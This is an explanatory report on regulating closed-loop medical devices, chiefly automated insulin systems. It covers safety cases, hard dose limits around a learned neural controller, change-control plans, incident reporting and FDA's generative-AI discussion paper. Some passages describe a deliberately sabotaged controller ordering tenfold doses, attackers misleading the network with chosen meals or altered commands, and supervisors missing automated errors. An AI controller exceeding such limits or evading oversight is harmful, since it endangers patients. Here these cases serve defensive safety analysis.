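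A single requirement can call for several tests. For example, the manufacturer has to show that treatment stays safe when a connection fails and when it returns. According to Innolitics, Omnipod 5 switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data and delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin. Engineers could prove that the timer triggers this mode, then confirm it by blocking the radio signal on a real device. They also have to test that the device handles and records events that occur while the connection is down, such as a blocked tube.

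Devices need separate tests for what happens when a lost connection returns. Tandem's version 7.9 software miscalculated the glucose trend across a gap in the readings when the connection returned.

The controller may receive glucose readings only from sensors FDA has cleared for this purpose, and may command only suitable pumps, unless FDA accepts an alternative. It must also operate safely when it receives data outside the specified range. A glucose value of 5,000 mg/dL would test this requirement, but not a false reading of 220, which is within the range.

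The regulation contains few numbers, with no minimum time in range, no maximum rate of severe hypoglycaemia and no cap on insulin. It leaves many judgements to FDA with the phrase "appropriate, as determined by FDA." This lets one regulation cover quite different controllers, but outsiders cannot tell from the text how much evidence was enough. When FDA authorised the first such controller, it warned that wrong calculations and delayed insulin could occur despite the testing, MobiHealthNews reported.

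### Joining the evidence in a safety case

The special controls require a traceability analysis, which links every hazard to a safeguard and every safeguard to a test in the final design. If the manufacturer lists a false high glucose reading as a hazard, the analysis might link it to a cap on insulin and the cap to its test. This prevents forgotten hazards and untested safeguards, but it does not show that the cap is low enough.

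A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a device is safe enough for a particular use. The FDA recommends one in its guidance on infusion pumps.

Take the earlier sensor that reads 220 mg/dL when the true value is 150, with 0.5 units of insulin on board and a cap of 1 extra unit. The manufacturer might argue that this fault rarely causes severe hypoglycaemia because:

- the pump never delivers more than 1 extra unit over the relevant hours, as a software proof and hardware tests show
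- this amount leaves nearly all intended patients with a safe glucose level, according to virtual patients that the manufacturer has checked against clinical data
- most of the remaining patients notice symptoms and eat sugar in time, according to studies of users.

The argument can be used to identify changes that would cause harm. A patient with a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit settles at 75 mg/dL after 1.5 units, but the same dose would lower glucose to 30 mg/dL in a patient with a correction factor of 80. The software proof remains valid, but the claim about patients fails, so the manufacturer needs a lower cap for insulin-sensitive patients.

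It also shows how much depends on independence. Suppose this sensor fault occurs once in 50 patient-years, the extra insulin is dangerous for one patient in 20, and one in five patients fails to respond. If these are independent, the rate of severe hypoglycaemia is

1/50 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 1 per 5,000 patient-years

But the most sensitive patients may be small children who cannot recognise their symptoms. If none of them responds, the rate rises to 1 per 1,000. These numbers are invented, but real ones would need the same scrutiny. A trial of 50 patient-years would probably show no events at either rate.

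The manufacturer usually writes the safety case and has an interest in its conclusion. A reviewer should therefore look for any patient, fault or combination of settings that would make the argument fail, instead of only checking that each claim has a test report.

### What a learned controller adds

A dose limit is no harder to prove for a neural network than for a formula. Venugopalan and colleagues took advantage of this by pairing a neural network with a simple PID-based controller. The network's insulin delivery can exceed the simple controller's by at most three hours' worth of basal insulin, and the system reduces any dose that would go over this limit.

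The limit was tested on 21 virtual patients, using a network sabotaged to order ten times the right dose. Without the limit, time in range fell from 88.4% to zero, and glucose stayed below 70 mg/dL throughout. With the limit, time in range was 78.2%. That average does not show how much of the remaining time was spent with high or low glucose, which matters a great deal after an overdose.

The limit also restricted the network when it worked properly. The effect varied with age:

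| Virtual patients | Time in range, simple controller alone | Time in range, network without limit | Time in range, network with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.3% | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Adolescents | 82.0% | 85.2% | 82.4% |
| Children | 77.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |

The limit removed nearly all of the network's advantage for adolescents. A manufacturer should measure the network's benefit with the limit in place, since patients would never use the network without it.

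The simple controller reads the same glucose sensor as the network, and the team assumed that nobody had tampered with it. A false high reading could make both controllers order too much insulin. The limit would not stop this, because it restricts only the difference between their doses.

The claim about glucose is much harder to support for a learned controller. A network that uses three hours of readings, with 36 values between 40 and 400 mg/dL, can receive about 10⁹² different sequences. Nobody can test them all, but engineers can use software to search for sequences that produce large doses, then test those on virtual patients. Venugopalan and colleagues also consider an attacker who serves the user a meal with a calculated amount of carbohydrate to mislead the network.

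Developers also have to keep the training and test patients separate, since learned policies can perform much worse on patients they have not seen. Testing on new virtual patients from the same simulator only partly solves this. If the simulator makes all patients absorb insulin too quickly, the training and test patients share that error, so the test will not reveal it. Testing on a different simulator, and then in people, gives stronger evidence.

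Human evidence for this design is very limited. Of the seven people who used Venugopalan and colleagues' system, six used only its low-glucose alerts and one used the whole system to deliver insulin. One person's use can reveal practical problems but not the rate of rare failures.

Retraining the network creates a different controller, even if the rest of the software stays the same. The proof of the dose limit still applies, but the simulations and clinical trials tested the old network, so the developer has to show which of those results still hold.

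## Keeping limits and overrides effective after release

Tests before release cover one version of a device, used with the patients, drugs and sensors of that time. All of these change afterwards, so a limit that was right at release can become too loose or too tight even if nobody adjusts it.

### How safeguards decay

Suppose an insulin system caps delivery at four times the basal rate, and the patient's basal rate is 1 unit an hour. The patient then loses a lot of weight and needs only 0.6 units an hour. Until someone updates the profile, the cap stays at 4 units an hour, which is now 6.7 times what the patient needs.

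A new drug can also make several limits wrong at once. Pumps are usually designed for insulin with 100 units per millilitre. If a patient fills the pump with insulin of twice that strength, every dose doubles, and so does every limit that the software counts in units, so a cap of 10 units an hour allows 20. With a faster-acting insulin, the software overestimates the insulin on board and holds back insulin that the patient needs until someone shortens the duration setting.

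FDA recommends that manufacturers have a process for detecting when another company changes a drug or component the device uses, and for checking whether the device still meets its specifications. If the device includes a blood-pressure monitor already on the market, the agency also wants the manufacturer to examine that monitor's recalls and incident reports. An error in the monitor's readings may be dangerous when a controller acts on them, even if it hardly matters when a nurse reads them.

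Staff change too. Suppose a ward trains all its nurses when it installs a device, a fifth of them leave each year, and their replacements learn from colleagues. After three years, only about half the nurses (0.8³, or 51%) have had the training. The time budget for a takeover may have been based on every nurse being trained.

These changes are gradual, and nobody is clearly responsible for noticing them. A hospital can reduce the problem by recording why each limit was set at its current value and when someone must review it. The neonatal unit in Cincinnati, for example, updated its drug library regularly. A patient at home depends on clinic visits or the device itself for the same check.

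### Reading the log

FDA recommends that closed-loop devices log mode switches (including fallbacks), user inputs, clinicians' interventions, the device's variables and settings, and the number of adjustments. Investigators can use the log after an injury, but it can also reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

An insulin controller might be allowed to deliver at most 3 units above basal in any three hours. One morning, its log shows that it stayed at this limit for eight hours, delivering about 8 extra units, while the sensor reading remained near 240 mg/dL. With a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, this should have lowered glucose by as much as 400 mg/dL. Something is wrong, and other entries in the log can help identify the cause.

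| What else the log shows | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose began to rise soon after the patient changed the infusion set | The set is leaking or blocked | Replace the set and test for ketones |
| The daily insulin total has risen for several days, with more than one set | Illness, a steroid or another change in the patient | Treat the cause and review the settings |
| A blood test entered in the morning was far below the sensor reading | The sensor reads too high | Replace the sensor |
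| The controller reaches the limit at the same time every night, and glucose later settles | The basal profile is out of date, or the limit is too tight | Review both with the clinic |
| The pattern began on the day of a software update | The new version behaves differently | Compare with other users of that version |

The share of time a device spends in automatic control can hide frequent interruptions. A device that drops into its fallback mode 12 times a day for two minutes each time is still in automatic control for 98% of the day, the same as a device with a single 24-minute interruption. The first device probably has a poor radio connection, and its user is probably learning to ignore alarms. A useful summary therefore includes the number of interruptions as well as their total length.

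Manufacturers need to measure overrides against hours of use and allow for chance variation. Suppose anaesthetists at one hospital usually intervene 12 times per 1,000 hours of automatic control, and one month they intervene 22 times in 1,000 hours. If interventions are independent, chance alone produces a count that high in about 6 months out of 1,000, so the jump is worth investigating. But a manufacturer that follows 500 such hospitals should expect about three jumps like this every month by chance. It can look for jumps that persist, or that appear in many hospitals after the same update. A change confined to one hospital is more likely to come from new staff or different patients.

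If the rate of staff interventions suddenly drops from 12 to 4 per 1,000 hours, the device may have improved, or staff may have stopped watching it. The log can help to distinguish these explanations if it also records how often intervention was needed. Suppose blood pressure fell dangerously low 20 times per 1,000 hours both before and after the change. Staff used to act on up to 60% of these episodes and now act on at most 20%, so the hospital has a problem with supervision.

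Logs record that a user pressed a button or that an alarm sounded, but not why the user pressed it or whether anyone heard the alarm. If the phone's clock runs seven minutes ahead of the pump's, a dose can also appear after the fall in glucose it caused.

Someone also has to read the logs. When the FDA requested comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, the American Hospital Association asked for risk-based standards under which vendors would evaluate their devices after deployment, and listed "model drift" among the problems that existing rules do not fully cover (AHA, 2025). CTA, a technology trade association, told the FDA that there were few established protocols for deciding who should monitor generative AI tools after hospitals start using them. Manufacturers can compare thousands of users, while a hospital knows its own patients and staffing, so neither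 can interpret the logs properly without information from the other.

### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which slows improvements to software that learns from data. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe future changes in its original application. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

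The plan's three parts describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. For example, an insulin company might plan to retrain the network that detects meals. The plan could allow new weights but no new inputs, and require a test on records from 500 patients whose data was not used in training. The company could not release the new version if it missed more meals or caused more low glucose than the old one.

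FDA authorised the first such plans as early as 2020, before Congress gave it explicit authority and before it had written guidance on them, according to a law firm alert, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024.

FDA published a draft of its broader guidance on the lifecycle of AI-enabled devices, from design to monitoring, in January 2025. *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), a November opinion article in The Progressive, describes the guidance on planned changes as final but says only that FDA has "developed" the lifecycle guidance, which suggests that the lifecycle guidance is still a draft.

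Congress may loosen the procedure further. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* reports that a discussion draft by Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, would give FDA new authority to evaluate software changes on a rolling basis. The committee took comments on the draft until 1 December 2026.

### Whether an update should be able to change a hard limit

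There is a reasonable case for including hard limits in a change plan, because limits go out of date and one that is too tight harms patients every day. If records from 100,000 users show that a cap regularly leaves people with high glucose, waiting a year for a new review prolongs that harm.

A hard limit protects patients from mistakes in the rest of the software, including mistakes in an update. If one update retrains the controller and also raises the limit, a single error by the same team can affect both. The limit then no longer protects patients independently when they most need it.

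Ordinary performance data can also make a higher cap look better than it is. The earlier patient had 0.5 units of insulin on board and a cap of 1 extra unit. If their glucose is truly 220 mg/dL, it settles at 145. Raising the cap to 1.5 units brings it down to 120, and a test on patients with working sensors would show this improvement. But if the sensor reads 220 when the true value is 150, the same change lowers the patient's final glucose from 75 to 50 mg/dL. Reviewers who judged the new cap by average time in range would approve it, because sensor faults are too rare to affect the average.

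Small changes can also add up. If a plan allows each update to raise the cap by 10%, five updates can raise it by 61%. The plan therefore has to define any permitted range relative to the value that FDA originally reviewed.

Lowering a cap cannot make an overdose larger, but it can cause undertreatment, so it needs its own tests, for example on virtual patients who are ill or in late pregnancy. A plan could reasonably allow a manufacturer to lower a cap within a stated range, or to adjust softer limits inside the hard one. Raising the outermost limit should require a separate review, because the evidence for the device's safety after a fault depends on that limit. Recalculating a patient's personal limit with an unchanged formula should not need that review, provided the result stays below the outermost limit.

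The same separation helps against cyberattacks, which FDA lists among the hazards manufacturers should analyse. If someone alters a command on its way from a phone to a pump, a limit inside the pump still restricts the dose. This works only if the attacker cannot change the limit through the same connection, so the pump should not accept a new limit from the device that sends dose commands. A maximum dose also does not protect against a command to stop insulin, or against a long series of false but plausible glucose readings that each lead to a permitted dose. Limits reduce the damage an attacker can do, but the system still needs authentication and secure updates.

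### What incident reports can show

American manufacturers must tell FDA when one of their devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals have narrower reporting duties, and patients and individual clinicians may report voluntarily. FDA warns that the reports cannot establish how often a problem occurs or what caused it.

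Incident reports are most useful for revealing unforeseen kinds of failure, such as an app that drains a pump's battery. The number of reports is harder to interpret because it depends on publicity and on how many people use the device. Reports of injuries from leaking Omnipod 5 pods, for example, rose sharply after the recall became public.

Reports seldom show whether AI or a missed override was to blame. For example, paramedics find a patient at 3 a.m. with a glucose of 38 mg/dL, and the manufacturer reports that the pump worked to specification. The sensor may have read too high. A self-adjusting component may have raised the basal rate over the previous week. The patient may have entered carbohydrates at 11 p.m. but never eaten them, or slept through an alarm.

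The log can confirm a raised basal rate or a meal entry, but only a blood test taken near the time can reveal a sensor error. An event may also have two causes. If the self-adjusting component raised the dose and the patient slept through the alarm, one writer might attribute the event to "the algorithm" and another to "user error". FDA notes that manufacturers can use logged data in their reports, including reports of faults in how people use automation. A report with the software version, the last hours of the log and the time of each alarm would be much more informative than a description from memory.

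Some errors are never reported because nobody notices them, such as when a controller masks a patient's decline, or a supervisor misses a moderate overdose and the patient recovers. Report counts therefore underestimate failures of supervision in particular.

Research on AI-enabled devices has run into the same obstacles. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined FDA's reports on roughly 950 such devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for assessing their safety. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Most of these devices analyse images or advise, so the figures are limited evidence about devices that deliver treatment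 automatically.

In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are. FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured. The increase is worth investigating, but the reports were unconfirmed, surgeons may have been using the system more often, and its current owner said there was no credible evidence of a causal link. To find out whether AI was responsible, investigators would need the number of operations with each version and the recorded positions of the instruments.

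### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or other new content in response to open-ended requests. On its page for the paper, FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy and does not address whether FDA has the legal authority for the ideas in it. The paper contains 26 questions, and the comment period ended on 19 October.

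Few of today's closed-loop devices are likely to contain generative AI, and sources disagree about whether any device uses it in a regulated way. MedTech Dive reports that none on the market does. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, cites UpDoc as an example, which FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed clinical protocol. This resembles a learned controller inside a hard limit, since the language model talks to the patient but the protocol determines the treatment.

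The paper rates risk along two axes. One is how independently the software acts, in four steps:

1. It gives information without pointing to a particular action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease.
2. It directs the user towards an action, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care.
3. It takes action under a clinician's supervision.
4. It takes action with full autonomy.

The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, which ranges from limited to severe. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting basal insulin ranks high even though a person still has to act on it. Among fully autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. A generative controller that changed insulin doses by itself would presumably rank near the top on both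 axes.

FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. Software for patients might receive a higher rating than the same software for clinicians, because patients are less able to check the output. Sending too many or too few people to the emergency department would count as a failure.

The paper treats supervised action as less risky than full autonomy. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes this supervision as continuous. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) explains that oversight decreases as software becomes more autonomous, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm.

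That holds only if supervisors catch errors, and research on automation shows that how often they do varies widely. Two supervised devices could therefore fall in the same category even though far more errors reach patients with one of them. A manufacturer that claims the lower rating should have to show how many planted faults its intended supervisors notice while doing their other work.

The paper separately discusses agentic systems, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks or use other software as tools, but it does not propose separate rules for them. Covington notes that some of these systems may not count as medical devices. The abilities FDA might test include planning within safety boundaries, recognising when a tool has returned an error, and stopping for a person's approval before an irreversible action.

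The chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps in a task. If a system performs each of ten steps correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, it completes the whole task correctly about 90% of the time. Requiring human approval before irreversible actions is sensible for a single prescription, but not for the many small doses given by an automated insulin system, all of which are irreversible. For these systems, a hard limit on the total dose has to provide most of the protection that approval provides elsewhere.

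### Monitoring in exchange for less testing

The paper also asks whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The manufacturer might periodically repeat its original tests, have independent clinicians review samples of the output, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours this approach, partly because studies before release can bankrupt a company with no revenue. Lenz points out that FDA has offered similar flexibility for other devices but has been reluctant to use it.

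The mathematics of rare events partly supports the idea. A trial of 50 patient-years has a 95% chance of missing a harm that occurs once in 1,000 patient-years. With 100,000 users, the same harm happens about eight times a month. But monitoring detects it only after patients have been hurt, and if one case in ten is reported to the manufacturer, that is less than one report a month. The exchange makes more sense for software whose errors a clinician can correct than for a controller whose first serious error may be fatal. A hard limit could make the exchange more acceptable by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be while the evidence accumulates.

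Generative devices can also change without any action by their manufacturer, because many rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and updates. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that such models can affect which requests a device refuses. If a manufacturer relies on the model to refuse dangerous requests, another company controls that safeguard and might suddenly weaken it. The manufacturer can insist on a fixed version and advance notice of changes, but a limit in its own software is more dependable.

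FDA suggests that foundation model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device manufacturers could then refer to. The manufacturer would still have to show that its own device is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

The director of FDA's digital health centre, Rick Abramson, has said that the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington expects that this could take months or years, and notes that guidance on AI devices came years after a similar discussion paper in 2019. Lawyers disagree about how much FDA can do under its existing powers. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before release fit existing procedures, while some of the monitoring proposals may need new powers. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A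 Break From The Past* argues that the approach as a whole would almost certainly require Congress to change the law.

### Who answers for an error the supervisor missed

The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. One of the main disagreements was over responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of their devices. They argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate what they make.

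Business groups put more weight on the people who use the devices. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but wants clear criteria for placing a device on them. It asks FDA to consider any human reviewer between the output and the treatment, including that person's qualifications, and not to assume that software for patients is riskier. It also warns that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage manufacturers to design around them instead of around the risks.

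These positions conflict when a supervisor misses an error. If a manufacturer receives a lower risk rating because a clinician watches the device, it benefits from that clinician's vigilance. Blaming only the clinician would be hard to justify when that vigilance fails in a way that experiments have predicted for decades. But a manufacturer cannot prevent a hospital from assigning one nurse to too many devices.

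On 9 November, the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, decided to seek laws that protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient.

This policy fits advisory software better than closed-loop devices. A closed-loop device changes the dose without recommending it first, so a doctor who fails to notice a wrong dose has not declined a recommendation. The device may not be defective either. A patient can be harmed even when the sensor, controller and anaesthetist all perform roughly as expected, for example if the sensor drifts within its stated accuracy, the controller follows its design and the anaesthetist checks the infusion rate ten minutes too late.

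A fairer approach would look at who could have prevented the harm at each step. The manufacturer should answer for a missing limit, an alarm that gave too little time, or a plan that relied on more attention than people can sustain. The hospital should answer for staffing, training and any limits it failed to review. A clinician who silenced a clear alarm without looking at the patient bears some responsibility, but one who had no warning bears little. Investigators need a log that shows what the device displayed, when it sounded an alarm and what each person did. The manufacturer and the patient or family need access to that log too.
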